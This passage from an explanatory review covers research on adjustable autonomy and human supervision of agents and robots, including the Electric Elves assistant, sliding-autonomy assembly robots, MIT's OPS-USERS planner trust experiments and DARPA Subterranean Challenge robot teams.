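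Scerri and colleagues find that postponing helps most when an answer is neither very likely nor very unlikely. The extra time is unnecessary if the coordinator is about to reply and wasted if the coordinator has gone to bed. They also show that the right number of postponements varies with the problem. In simulations with between three and 25 possible decision makers, 70 percent of the best strategies transferred control more than once. But the penalty for waiting grew exponentially in all those simulations, which favours taking control back.

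### Friday's second version

In the office, users took about five minutes to answer a question on their desktop computers, an hour on a handheld device, and two days to decide whether they wanted to give a presentation. Their judgment could be about as good as Friday's or ten times better, depending on the meeting.

The researchers therefore rebuilt Friday around a *Markov decision process*, which lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probabilities of what happens next, and the rewards or penalties that follow. A standard algorithm finds the best action in every situation. For each meeting, Friday had 2,800 situations, which combined details such as the user's location and the time left. Friday received penalties for keeping people waiting, postponing meetings and interrupting its user, and it could not postpone a meeting a fourth time.

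The simpler model of expected utility shows why Friday needed several strategies. Scerri and colleagues calculated these values for a user who stays in one place:

| Meeting and user's location | Act | Ask | Ask, then act | Ask, postpone, then act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
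| Large meeting, user in the office | 14.6 | −7 trillion | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | −200,000 trillion | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The losses in the "ask" column are absurdly large because of the assumption that the harm from waiting grows exponentially. A late colleague doesn't do that much harm, and a gentler curve would make waiting look less disastrous. The other columns are more useful. Asking with a deadline was worth two to three times as much as acting at once if the user was in the office, but no more than acting at once if the user was away from a large meeting. Postponing after asking made little difference when the user was in the office and was harmful when the user was away.

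Ten people used Electric Elves heavily from June to December 2000, and the assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of those changes without being told to. According to Scerri and colleagues, the new version never repeated the earlier catastrophic mistakes. For example, it avoided the 50 small postponements by planning ahead and choosing a single long delay. But the users included the system's own developers, and the new version wasn't compared with a simpler fix, such as forbidding Friday to cancel anything important.

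Some users also adapted to Friday by arriving a minute or two early, in case it decided they were late and delayed the meeting. Others set limits in advance by forbidding Friday to move meetings to lunchtime or requiring it to ask them in certain circumstances. IMPACT's working agreements later let operators set limits in advance too.

As the researchers raised the penalty for postponing, Friday became more likely to ask the user, and then less likely. When the penalty was very small, Friday could safely postpone without asking. When it was very large, Friday could safely rule out postponing. In between, a wrong choice was both likely and serious, so Friday needed the user's judgment. A designer who raises the penalty for mistakes to make a machine consult people more may therefore find that it consults them less.

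The Markov decision process was not always necessary. The group chose speakers for its research meetings by an automated auction, and somebody had to decide when to close the bidding. Conditions varied little between auctions, so three lines of code that asked the team leader and then acted closed them within a few hours of when the Markov decision process did. A fixed deadline can work well if the harm from waiting and the chance of an answer hardly change.

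Friday handled each decision separately, so it did not account for the queues that form when one person receives several requests. The assistants also did not consider one another's plans, so one Friday could interrupt its user unnecessarily about a meeting that another was about to postpone. Scerri and colleagues left both problems to later work.

### Three robots and a square frame

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University faced similar choices with physical robots. They were preparing for construction in space, where human labour is scarce and delays make remote control tedious. In their version of sliding autonomy, a human and the robots could pass control of all or part of a task back and forth.

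In *Coordinated Multiagent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly*, Sellner, Heger and colleagues (2006) had three robots build a square frame from four beams and four connectors. The connectors stood on wheels and could roll away when a beam pushed against them, so a robotic crane held each one still while a wheeled robot with an arm pushed the beam in. A third robot supplied the camera images that the other two relied on. No robot could do another's job, so a delay to one soon held up the others.

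The robots decided whether to ask for help by comparing two expected times, one if the human made the next attempt and one if they made it themselves. The second is

*p* × (time to succeed) + (1 − *p*) × (time to fail + expected time to finish afterwards),

where *p* is the robots' chance of success. Suppose the human always succeeds and takes 100 seconds. The robots take 60 seconds when they succeed and waste 120 when they fail. If they succeed 80 percent of the time and hand over after a failure, they can expect to need 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 220 = 92 seconds, so they should try first. If one failure means that their chance on the next attempt is only 50 percent, another try would take 140 seconds on average, and they should ask.

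The system based these estimates on past attempts by the robots and by the particular operator, and it allowed for novices getting faster with practice. Operators rarely gave control back voluntarily, so the system also set a deadline. If an attempt ran well beyond the operator's usual time, the system counted it as a failure and could then request control back.

This method could be awkward for operators. An operator who tried to return a task would probably get it back, because the software repeated its calculation and reached the same answer. The software also ignored how busy the operator was, and could ask one person for help with several tasks at once.

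The software treated carrying out a task and checking its progress as separate jobs, so the operator could take over one and leave the other to the robots, which reduced the disruption. When the camera robot lost sight of a part, the operator could steer the camera while the software watched for the bar code that identified the part. When a robot was inserting a beam into a connector, it could push while the operator judged from the video whether the beam was in. If the operator took over the crane, the camera robot watched for the connector to be secure, and the team then continued automatically. This worked as long as the operator roughly followed the robots' plan. An operator who did extra work first, or undid an earlier step, could leave the other robots out of sync with the work.

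### Faster than a human, more reliable than robots alone

Sellner and colleagues compared four arrangements. Each attempt consisted of building one side of the square.

| Arrangement | Who could transfer control | What the operator did | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Nobody | Controlled all three robots throughout | 24 |
| Mixed-initiative sliding autonomy | The operator or the robots | Watched constantly and stepped in at will | 40 |
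| System-initiative sliding autonomy | The robots | Did another task with the screens off, and listened for requests | 32 |
| Full autonomy | Nobody | Took no part | 24 |

Teleoperation was slowest, taking one operator 729 seconds a side and the other 911. The three arrangements with some autonomy averaged between 437 and 492 seconds. Success rates generally rose with human involvement, from 75 percent under full autonomy to an average of 96 percent under teleoperation. Operators rated their workload roughly half as high under sliding autonomy as under teleoperation.

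The difference in reliability matters more for the whole frame than for one side. If each side succeeds or fails independently, robots with a 75 percent success rate will complete all four sides without a failure only 32 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for robots with a 96 percent success rate. A failed attempt could end the job in orbit, but on Earth somebody can walk over and reset it, so robots that work twice as fast may be the better choice there. The average times also leave out failed attempts, which makes the less reliable arrangements look better than they are.

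Heger and Singh (2006), in *Sliding Autonomy for Complex Coordinated Multi-Robot Tasks*, report that sliding autonomy brought a three-robot assembly team close to the speed of full autonomy and the reliability of teleoperation. Results from Sellner and colleagues support the speed claim better than the reliability claim. When only the robots could transfer control, one operator's success rate was no better than the robots' alone. Robots do not ask for help with a problem they fail to notice, and an operator whose screens are off cannot notice it either.

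The experiment had only two operators, both members of the project. The researchers had hoped to use outsiders, but after 14 hours of training the novices were still three times slower than the experts. The two forms of sliding autonomy also differed both in whether the operator could step in and in whether the operator was watching, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of being allowed to intervene from the benefit of paying attention.

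The two operators also disagreed about which form was less work. One reported a low workload when only the robots could transfer control, while the other found that arrangement frustrating. Sellner and colleagues suggest that the robots may have interrupted the second operator too often, since their method sends more tasks to people who are good at them. *Human-Robot Teams for Large-Scale Assembly* (Simmons, Singh and colleagues, 2007) summarises the group's experiments as showing a much lower workload for operators who did not have to watch constantly, but two people with opposite reactions are weak evidence for that. The group's earlier paper, *Results in Sliding Autonomy for Multi-robot Spatial Assembly* (Heger, Hiatt and colleagues, 2005), reported that mental demand rose in proportion to the gain in efficiency. That is hard to reconcile with the later finding that teleoperation was both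 the slowest arrangement and the most demanding.

A later study of a single remotely operated robot, *Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment*, found a clearer trade-off. People worked more efficiently and had a lower workload when the robot initiated changes in autonomy, but they were more aware of the situation when they initiated the changes themselves.

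### Time to catch up

An operator who has been doing something else must also work out what has happened before deciding anything, so the delay after a request includes the time to catch up as well as the time to respond. Sellner and colleagues tested whether a replay of the last few seconds would help. Thirty-two people played a video game between trials, then watched a recording of a robot trying to insert a beam and identified why it had asked for help.

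People answered fastest after a replay of five to ten seconds that combined the robot's camera view with a simple diagram of the beam and connector. They answered more accurately after 20 seconds, and with additional camera views, but took longer. The best replay therefore depends on how much waiting delays the team. If the other robots are idle, a short replay may be better, unless a wrong diagnosis would send the team on a long, useless repair. The experiment measured only how long people took to identify the problem, so it could not show how much time a wrong diagnosis would waste.

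## Trust in an automated planner: the MIT experiments with unlike vehicles

The Carnegie Mellon robots requested help with one step of a job at a time. When software plans for a whole team, the supervisor decides, sometimes more than once a minute, whether to replace the team's entire plan with a new one. Researchers at MIT studied how people handle this decision in a series of experiments with a simulation called OPS-USERS.

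One operator guides four different vehicles: a helicopter drone, a fixed-wing drone, an uncrewed boat and an armed aircraft. The vehicles search an area of land and water for moving targets, track those they find, and attack the hostile ones. *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* (Cummings, How and colleagues, 2011) describes how the system divides the decisions.

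| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Where to search | The vehicles, but the operator can add areas |
| Whether a target is hostile, and how important it is | The operator |
| Which tasks go into the plan | Software proposes a list; the operator approves or changes it |
| Which vehicle does which task, and by what route | The vehicles |
| When to refuel | The vehicles |
| Whether to fire | The operator |

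The task list therefore falls under management by consent, while vehicle assignment is fully automatic. An operator can ask for a search of the north-east corner but can't choose which vehicle goes there.

### How the vehicles divide the work

The vehicles divide the approved tasks among themselves using the *consensus-based bundle algorithm*, a kind of auction with two phases. First, each vehicle picks the set of tasks that would earn it the most points. Its bid for each task is the number of points the task would add to its plan. The vehicles then exchange bids with their neighbours, and each task goes to the highest bidder. The two phases repeat until the assignments stop changing.

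Suppose two rescue drones have to search a wood, a stream and the area around a hut, and each has enough battery for two of these tasks. Drone 1 would gain 10 points from the wood and another 6 from adding the stream. Drone 2 would gain 9 points from the stream and another 4 from adding the hut.

| | Wood | Stream | Hut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 bids | 10 | 6 | No bid |
| Drone 2 bids | No bid | 9 | 4 |
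| Winner of the first round | Drone 1 | Drone 2 | Drone 2 |

Drone 1 has lost the stream, so it has room for another task. Adding the hut to the wood would raise its score by 5 points, so it bids 5 in the second round and takes the hut from drone 2. Drone 2 would gain only 3 points from adding the wood, less than drone 1's bid of 10, so the auction ends. The team's total is now 24 points, up from 23 after the first round.

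The drones divide the tasks by exchanging only bids, so neither has to know the other's position or battery charge. In OPS-USERS, four vehicles could divide ten tasks in less than a second. As long as messages can travel between all the vehicles, the auction never gives the same task to two of them. The vehicles can swap tasks without asking the operator, and they keep following the last approved plan if they lose contact with the ground.

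But the auction picks the best vehicle for a task only according to the designers' scoring rule. If a volunteer finds the missing walker's glove beside the stream, the bids stay the same until the mountain rescue coordinator changes the priorities. Each vehicle in OPS-USERS also planned its own searches only four waypoints ahead, because the number of possible routes grows so quickly with their length. An operator could see a large unsearched area on the far side of the map and send the team there.

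The planner also ignored uncertainty about the vehicles' condition. *Mixed-initiative strategies for real-time scheduling of multiple unmanned vehicles* reports outdoor flight tests of how vehicle failures and an uncertain environment affect such a system.

### What human guidance added

Cummings, How and colleagues describe an experiment in which 31 people each supervised three ten-minute missions. The software flashed a button and played a sound when it had a better plan, every 30, 45 or 120 seconds depending on the mission. Participants could accept the plan, keep the old one, or try adding tasks to see whether the vehicles could fit them in.

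To measure what people contributed, the researchers had one operator run 27 missions while accepting every plan immediately and never adding a search.

| | Effect of human guidance, compared with the obedient operator |
|---|---|
| Targets found | Up to 50% more, and at least 20% more at every prompting interval |
| Area searched | Up to 30% more with prompts every 30 or 45 seconds; no significant difference at 120 seconds |
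| Time for which the team kept track of targets | No measurable improvement |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No significant difference |

People helped with searching, where they could judge which places were worth another look, but not with tracking, which depends on quickly calculating where several moving targets will be and which vehicle can get back to each in time. The planner already kept track of targets 79 to 99 percent of the time, so people had little room to improve on it.

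The 50 percent figure is close to a best case. Cummings, How and colleagues calculated it from only the nine of 31 participants who followed the instruction to look at new plans when prompted. These nine also did significantly better than the other 22.

*Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles* (Clare, 2013) gives a more typical figure from a later experiment, in which 48 people each supervised two 20-minute missions. The participants could change the plan, and on average they searched 63.0 percent of the area, 12 percent more than the 56.2 percent searched in a mission with an obedient operator. The best participant reached 85.0 percent, but in 16 of the 96 missions, or one in six, people searched less than the obedient operator had.

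Neither comparison shows whether the benefit came from changing plans or from adding searches, because the obedient operator did neither. If it came mostly from adding searches, designers could let operators mark areas on the map and stop asking them to approve every plan, which would save a good deal of work.

### Did ignoring the prompts cause the poor results?

Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, had already analysed the missions with 30-, 45- and 120-second prompts. They found that rapid replanning could raise the operator's workload and make the whole team perform worse, as it did for people who ignored the prompts and replanned on their own schedule.

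The researchers called the nine participants who followed the prompts "consenters". The name is slightly misleading, because they agreed to look at a plan when the software offered one but changed about 30 percent of the plans they saw. They also found more targets than the operator who changed nothing, so disagreement with the planner's proposals can't explain the other participants' poor results. Those results were associated with disagreement about when to replan.

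Even answering prompts promptly may not have caused the better performance. The researchers grouped people afterwards by how they had behaved, and the groups differed in other ways. The consenters played more video games than average and had no military experience, and negative attitudes towards drones were associated with poor performance. A practised gamer might answer prompts promptly and also run the mission well, without the first causing the second. Poor performance could also have delayed the answers, because someone who has fallen behind has less time to look at new plans.

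The evidence that replanning too often does harm is stronger, because the researchers set the prompting intervals and gave them to each person in random order. People who replanned rapidly by choice may have suffered in the same way. To test this directly, researchers could tell a random half of the participants to answer every prompt and the other half to replan whenever they liked.

Some participants had reasons for not following the planner. Clare (2010), in *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, reports that about 35 percent found the planner frustrating. One complained that it "doesn't have same priorities I do". The MIT group then tested two possible remedies, letting operators choose how often the software prompted them and letting them change the planner's objectives.

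### Letting operators set the pace

In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012), 29 people who had already used the simulation each supervised three 15-minute missions. Prompts came every 30, 45 or 120 seconds at first, but a new on-screen dial let operators choose any interval from one second to six minutes, or turn the prompts off.

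The operators used the dial in 62 percent of the missions, but the starting value had a strong influence. The median of the missions' average intervals was 30 seconds when the interval started at 30, 45 seconds when it started at 45, and 93 seconds when it started at 120. Designers who let operators choose the pace therefore still influence it heavily through the default they set.

Workload had differed between the fixed intervals, but with the dial it did not differ between the starting intervals. The dial did not improve performance overall. In missions that started with a prompt every 30 seconds, operators found the fewest targets and kept track of them least well. They destroyed more hostile targets in missions that started at 45 seconds than in those that started at any other interval.

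These differences are puzzling, because the starting interval had no significant effect on how often people looked at new plans. Perhaps the prompts themselves did some of the harm, since a sound and a flashing button every 30 seconds can distract an operator who has no intention of responding. If so, the main drawback of frequent proposals is the interruption, and a quieter signal might help more than a control for adjusting the interval.

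The best pace of replanning also depends on the goal. In *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Maere and Clare (2010) reported that with more replanning, the team destroyed more targets but tracked them less well.

Clare, Maere and Cummings distinguish changing the prompting interval from adjustable autonomy, because the vehicles have the same powers whatever the interval. The interval still affects how closely the coordinator supervises them. If the coordinator turns the prompts off, the vehicles keep working from an old list of tasks until he or she remembers to check.

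### Letting operators change the goal

A planner needs an *objective function*, a rule that scores every possible plan. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues let some operators change this rule during the mission. The goals they could choose from were searching more area, carrying out the operator's own search requests, tracking targets, destroying hostile ones and saving fuel.

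A selected goal had a weight of 1 and an unselected goal a weight of 0.05. The exception was destroying targets, which had a weight of zero when unselected so that the planner would not schedule an attack unless the operator selected that goal. Suppose plan A scores 0.8 for area and 0.3 for tracking, while plan B scores 0.4 and 0.9. If the planner adds up the weighted scores and the other goals make no difference, plan A wins when the operator selects only area, and plan B wins when the operator selects only tracking.

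| Goals selected | Plan A | Plan B | Planner proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area only | 0.815 | 0.445 | A |
| Tracking only | 0.34 | 0.92 | B |
| Both | 1.1 | 1.3 | B |

Thirty people each supervised two 20-minute missions, one with fixed orders and one with orders that changed every five minutes. One group could not change the planner's goals, another could select one goal at a time, and a third could select any combination.

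The three groups did not differ significantly in the area they searched or in how many targets they found, tracked or destroyed over the whole mission. Participants who could combine goals answered questions about the situation more accurately than the other two groups. They were also more confident and rated their own performance higher, although it was not measurably better.

Selecting a single goal worked well when the orders contained a single goal. When the changing orders began with five minutes of searching, the single-goal group found the most targets in that time. But three people in this group destroyed hostile targets while the orders forbade it, and nobody in the other groups did. People in the single-goal group also had to adjust the planner about 28 times in a mission, compared with 12 for people who could combine goals. Each adjustment was another chance to make a mistake and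 may have led to the forbidden attacks, though Clare, Cummings and colleagues also considered inexperience and poor training as possible causes.

Giving operators more control over the planner did not remove their frustration. One participant who could combine goals wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." Operators still couldn't see why the planner left a task out, and a vehicle that looked idle might have been about to refuel.

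### What people say, what they do and what is justified

Operators can rate their trust in a planner highly and still rewrite its plans. *Stated trust* is what they report when asked, while *actual reliance* is what they do, such as accepting a plan or letting the automation determine where the vehicles search. Calibrated trust requires *justified* reliance, which matches how well the automation performs the task in question.

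A person may rely on the planner more when workload is high, even if their opinion of it has not changed. One of Clare's participants wrote that when a lot was happening "it was easier to just trust" the planner. A record of accepted plans would show more reliance at such moments.

Clare tried to influence trust before the missions began, a technique psychologists call *priming*. After training, a third of his 48 participants read six favourable comments about the planner from earlier participants, a third read six critical ones, and the rest read none. The planner was good but not the best possible, so Clare's computer model predicted that distrust would help by making people intervene more. It predicted that people who read the critical comments would search 68.6 percent of the area, compared with 60.3 percent for those who read the favourable ones.

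Reading favourable comments raised participants' stated trust by 14 percent compared with reading nothing, while reading critical comments did not lower it significantly. By the end of the experiment the three groups' trust no longer differed significantly, presumably because the participants had seen the planner work for themselves. The groups also did not differ significantly in how much area they searched, so the prediction did not hold for the participants as a whole.

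It came closer for the 18 participants who played video games at least once a week. These gamers began with more trust in the planner than the other participants, then lost some during the missions. In *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Clare, Cummings and Repenning (2015) reported that gamers primed towards lower trust performed 10 percent better than those primed towards higher trust. The thesis describes how the two groups of gamers behaved differently.

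| Critical comments compared with favourable ones | Stated trust | Actual reliance | Area searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamers | Lower | Lower: they replanned more often and added more searches | About 10% more |
| Other participants | Lower | No significant difference in behaviour | No significant difference |

A few critical comments changed what people who were not regular gamers said about the planner, but not how they used it. A designer who relied on questionnaires would have thought the priming worked on everyone.

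The evidence for a benefit to gamers is tentative. It comes from comparing five people with six, and Clare decided to examine gamers closely only after seeing other results. The difference in area searched was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.086), although it was among gamers who had seen an easier performance target on the screen.

Distrust also had a drawback. Of the 14 missions in which somebody destroyed a friendly target or attacked against orders, 11 were run by people who had read the critical comments. On two occasions this group was also slower to answer messages than the group that had read favourable comments. Clare's preferred explanation is that they had less attention to spare and missed or misread their orders. In a real mission, the harm from attacking the wrong target would outweigh the benefit of searching a few percent more area.

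The right amount of trust in this planner depended on the task. It tracked targets well without help, but most people could improve its searching, so an operator who trusted it appropriately would leave the tracking alone and question the search plan. Priming operators with a general warning that the software makes poor decisions is a crude way to produce that pattern, because they still don't know which decisions to check. Training them on the planner's typical mistakes, such as neglecting distant areas, would be more likely to work.

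Recent work with robots also shows why stated trust is an incomplete measure. In an experiment by Jiang and colleagues (2026), better-chosen requests for help improved the results without significantly raising people's trust in the robot. Fan-out research by Perkins and colleagues (2025) suggests measuring reliance more directly, by comparing how long operators leave a robot alone with how long it can manage on its own.

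Most of this evidence comes from students and researchers who had little at stake. In Clare's experiment, the best performer won a $100 gift card, and a mistaken attack would have harmed no one. The US Army has begun to measure trust in more realistic conditions. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) discusses the Army's use of trust measures with crews who worked alongside armed robotic vehicles in live-fire exercises in Colorado in 2020.

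### Showing operators how well the planner is doing

People can sensibly adjust how much they rely on a planner only if they can see the results. Clare gave his participants a graph of how much area the team had searched, with a red line that he described as the average of earlier users. The line ended at 53 percent of the area for half of the participants and at 77 percent for the other half. He expected the higher line to make people dissatisfied with the planner and more willing to intervene.

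People who saw the higher line searched no more area and reported no less trust than those who saw the lower line, but they were 30 percent less confident about their performance. Pressure or frustration came up in the written comments of 79 percent of them, compared with 13 percent of those who saw the lower line. Some felt that the result was out of their control. The graph showed that the team was behind, but not whether the planner was at fault or what they could do about it.

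In one of each person's two missions, Clare also delayed the team's results on the graph by two minutes. The area searched did not change significantly, but people became worse at using new intelligence to mark unidentified targets as friendly or hostile. They classified 53 percent correctly, compared with 71 percent without the delay. The intelligence itself arrived on time, so the reason is unclear.

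Clare recommends that automated planners show the reasons for their decisions. If the screen shows that drone 4 skipped the wood because its battery is low, the coordinator can leave the plan alone. If drone 4 skipped it because the scoring rule gives woodland low priority, and the walker was last seen among the trees, the coordinator should overrule the plan.

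## When the link fails: robot teams underground in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge

A mountain rescue coordinator can overrule a bad plan only if the order reaches the drones. Underground, orders often don't get through, because rock and thick walls block radio signals. DARPA, the US defence research agency, designed the Subterranean Challenge around this problem. In its main events, between 2019 and 2021, teams of robots searched mines, an unfinished power station and a large cavern for objects such as backpacks, mobile phones and warm mannequins that stood in for survivors.

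Under the rules described in *NeBula* (Agha, Otsu and colleagues, 2021), a run lasted an hour. The team had no map of the course and could not enter it. One person outside could see the robots' data and send them commands, but only while there was a radio link. The team scored a point for each object it identified correctly and located to within five metres, as long as the report got out within the hour.

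Near the entrance, the supervisor could steer a robot by hand. A few bends further in, the robot had to do everything itself, and it might lose and regain contact several times in an hour. No single level of automation could suit the whole run. A robot that needed approval for each move (level 5) would have stopped permanently at the first bend where it lost the signal.

### Delay, interruption and loss

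A bad link can cause a steady delay, where every message arrives late; intermittent contact, where messages get through only at certain times or places; or loss of contact, where nobody knows whether any more messages will get through. The effect depends on what kind of command the vehicle is following.

| | Steering by hand | Waypoints | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady delay | The operator reacts to an old picture and corrects too late | Little harm if each leg takes much longer than the delay | Almost no harm |
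| Intermittent contact | Possible only during contact | The vehicle stops at its last waypoint until the next contact | The vehicle keeps working, perhaps with outdated priorities |
| Loss of contact | Impossible, so the vehicle must stop or take over | The vehicle finishes its list, then stops or comes home | The vehicle keeps working, but nobody learns what it has found unless it comes back |

Suppose a drone flies among trees at three metres a second, and the coordinator's correction takes effect two seconds after the drone's camera records a branch. The drone has flown six metres by then, which is probably too far. If the coordinator instead gives it a waypoint 300 metres away, the flight takes 100 seconds and a two-second delay hardly matters.

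When contact is intermittent, the drone's neglect time has to be at least as long as the gaps between contacts. A drone that makes contact every ten minutes but gets only enough waypoints for two minutes works 20 percent of the time. If it is told to search the whole wood, it can work for all ten minutes. But if a volunteer finds the walker's glove by the stream just after the drone loses contact, the drone will spend almost ten minutes searching the wrong place.

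Someone must decide in advance what a vehicle may do alone if it loses contact. As in the Electric Elves office, asking a question and waiting indefinitely for an answer is a poor strategy, because the question may never have arrived.

### Exploring without a supervisor

Agha and colleagues belonged to Team CoSTAR, a group from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and several universities. Their software, NeBula, was designed for robots that would spend most of a run out of contact. A typical mission goes like this:

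1. The leading robots explore and drop small radio relays behind them like breadcrumbs, which extends the network inwards from the entrance. The software chooses the spots from the map, the signal strength and the estimated capacity of the links.
2. The robots soon go beyond the reach of the relays and explore alone. Each one chooses where to go next and avoids collisions with the others.
3. A robot returns to the edge of the network, sends what it has found, and goes out again.
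4. If a robot is too slow, damaged or low on battery to return, a faster one can collect its data and carry them back. The team calls this robot a "data mule".

Deciding when to turn back is the hard part. Suppose a robot has found three objects and could expect to find one more in the ten minutes it would take to travel to the network and back. If it stays out and breaks down before its next visit, the team loses all three. Ignoring the risks of the trip itself, the robot should go back if the chance of such a breakdown is more than one in three. In a real search, the decision also depends on how important the news is. A drone should turn back at once if it has found the missing walker, but it can carry on if it has found another empty gully.

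The robots became more independent with each event. In a trial in a Colorado mine in April 2019, a wheeled robot turned into a side passage, lost its link and drove back to base, as its designers intended. At the first scored event four months later, one robot travelled 1.26 kilometres in a single run, spent long periods out of contact, and returned to communication range at the end. CoSTAR came second of 11 teams at that event and first of ten at the next, in the power station.

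The team later held its own trial in a lava tube in California. A four-legged robot travelled an average of 400 metres over four runs, and for entire runs the operator did nothing except start the mission. The runs ended when the robot had covered everything it could reach, so the trial shows that it could search a cave unaided, but not how well it would have chosen between passages if it had only an hour to search a course too large to finish.

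Regaining contact can also cause problems. At the 2019 event, robots stored all their data while out of range and flooded the network when they came back, causing delays for everyone else. CoSTAR then prioritized messages so that important ones would arrive even after an interruption and less important ones would not use up the capacity.

A supervisor can also choose how much contact to give up. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) reports that the winning team's supervisor could tell a robot to explore a particular area while staying within communication range, or send it to the edge of the mapped area to explore from there. Staying in range keeps the robot under supervision but limits how far it can go. At the first event, the CERBERUS supervisor told each robot where to go and how to get there. By the end, the supervisor mostly coordinated the group and paid little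 attention to how any one robot moved.

### The supervisor as bottleneck

One of CoSTAR's main lessons was that one person supervising a large mixed team became a bottleneck, even in the part of the course where the radio worked. Agha and colleagues found that the job demanded too much attention.

Intermittent contact makes this worse. If five drones each regain contact every 20 minutes, with pictures and questions that take the coordinator five minutes to handle, the coordinator has 25 minutes of work every 20 minutes. If three drones return together, the last has to wait ten minutes or leave again without an answer.

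CoSTAR's supervisors were so busy remembering what had to be done that they had little attention left for strategy, so the team introduced an assistant program called Copilot. It schedules tasks for people and machines together, treating the supervisor as a team member with limited time. It warns the supervisor when a robot gets stuck, tips over or loses its link, and suggests where to drop a relay. It can also deal with some problems itself, depending on the level of automation allowed.

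Copilot became more important when the organisers cut the number of people each team could have in the staging area from ten to five, including the supervisor. *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (2022) explains that Copilot takes over planning and scheduling, so the supervisor doesn't have to memorise checklists or ask a colleague to track them. The evidence that it reduces workload comes mostly from the team's own experience. The team had tried the first version only in realistic cave simulations or with a single robot, and using one robot is an easy test for software meant to help with many.

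### Sixteen search missions

If robots can search alone and their supervisor is overloaded, how much does the supervisor contribute? Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) investigated this in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, using the system of CSIRO Data61, an Australian-led team that had tied for first place in the final and lost on the tie-break.

They first analysed four one-hour runs in caves in Queensland. The operators had steered robots by hand for less than nine minutes in total, mostly to send them to new areas. All four runs scored four points. This suggested that the robots might not need much direction, so the researchers set up a controlled comparison.

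Two expert operators ran twelve 30-minute missions at a test site in Brisbane, with three or four ground robots and 16 hidden objects each time. The researchers changed the course each day. On each course, each operator first ran a mission with full control over the robots, then watched the robots do it without direction.

The second arrangement was nearly fully autonomous, but the operator still checked every detection before reporting it, because the robots' detectors raised many false alarms and the competition limited the number of reports. In the DARPA final, each team had only 45 reports for 40 objects. The researchers also placed the radio relays in advance, since the system couldn't yet decide where to drop them. The experiment therefore tested the value of human direction when communication was reasonably good.

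| Course and operator | Objects found with human direction | Objects found without it |
|---|---|---|
| Course 1, first operator | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, second operator | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, first operator | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, second operator | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, first operator | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, second operator | 16 | 16 |
| Total out of 96 | 90 | 79 |

Robinson and colleagues give the second total as 81, which seems to include two objects that the operator reported after time had run out.

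Seven of the 11 extra objects came from one pair of missions on Course 2, where an obstacle left only a narrow gap and the undirected robots made little progress beyond it. The operator thought a moment of steering or a couple of waypoints would have got them moving again. But the robots found 14 objects on the same course without help when the other operator was watching. The supervisor may therefore have helped mainly by preventing an occasional bad run, but six pairs of missions are too few to measure that effect reliably.

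Human direction also helped the robots cover about 11 percent more ground and detect the first object after 2 minutes 24 seconds on average, instead of 3 minutes 2 seconds. But detections waited longer for review when the operator was also directing the robots, 1 minute 43 seconds compared with 1 minute 8 seconds. Part of this difference may come from the order of the missions, because by the time the operators only watched, they had already searched the same course once and had some idea of what to expect.

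For 70 percent of the mission time, the operators used "directed autonomy", in which they told the robots which areas or tasks to prioritize, and the robots divided up the work and chose their routes. The operators steered by hand for only about two minutes per mission on average. The commands they found most useful were therefore also the ones least affected by a poor link.

Watching the robots work alone raised both operators' trust in them. One concluded it was best to "just leave them be, unless there's a clear-cut reason why you should intervene". An operator also recalled a cave run in which people lost confidence in the robots, took over, and rolled them onto their sides. Another time, an operator felt more inclined to intervene and thought his bad mood might be why. How often a supervisor intervenes is therefore a poor guide to how often the robots need help.

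### When novices and experts step in

Each of those operators had taken part in about 100 missions. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) studied what less experienced people do. Twenty-seven participants watched one simulated robot, running the CSIRO software, explore four tunnels. In each tunnel the robot ran into a planned difficulty, such as getting stuck in a narrow passage or returning to ground it had already covered. Participants could step in once per tunnel by placing a waypoint. The researchers then continued the simulation to see how much ground the robot covered.

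Novices stepped in significantly earlier than intermediate or experienced participants, often at the first clear sign of trouble. Experienced participants gave the robot more time to recover. The robot covered significantly more ground after help from experienced or intermediate participants than when left alone, but not after help from novices. Less experienced participants sometimes sent the robot into the narrow passage that was causing the trouble. In one tunnel, the robot did better without help.

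Novices were as confident in their interventions as the experts, at about 7 out of 10, while the intermediate group averaged 4.2. Only 19 people answered that question, and just five participants counted as experienced. The statistical analysis also appears to treat each person's four interventions as coming from four different people, which makes the differences between groups look more certain than they are.

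The link never failed in this experiment, so anyone who waited could still step in later. That is why an expert would wait while a drone is in the open. Once the drone flies behind a ridge, the coordinator can no longer step in, so a good coordinator might do so before it gets there.

Most participants, especially novices, wanted the robot to ask for help. The learned requests that Jiang's group tested on a real robot would do this, but they also need a communication link. A robot about to move out of contact should ask first, even if the problem is still a few minutes away.

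### Delays between the vehicles

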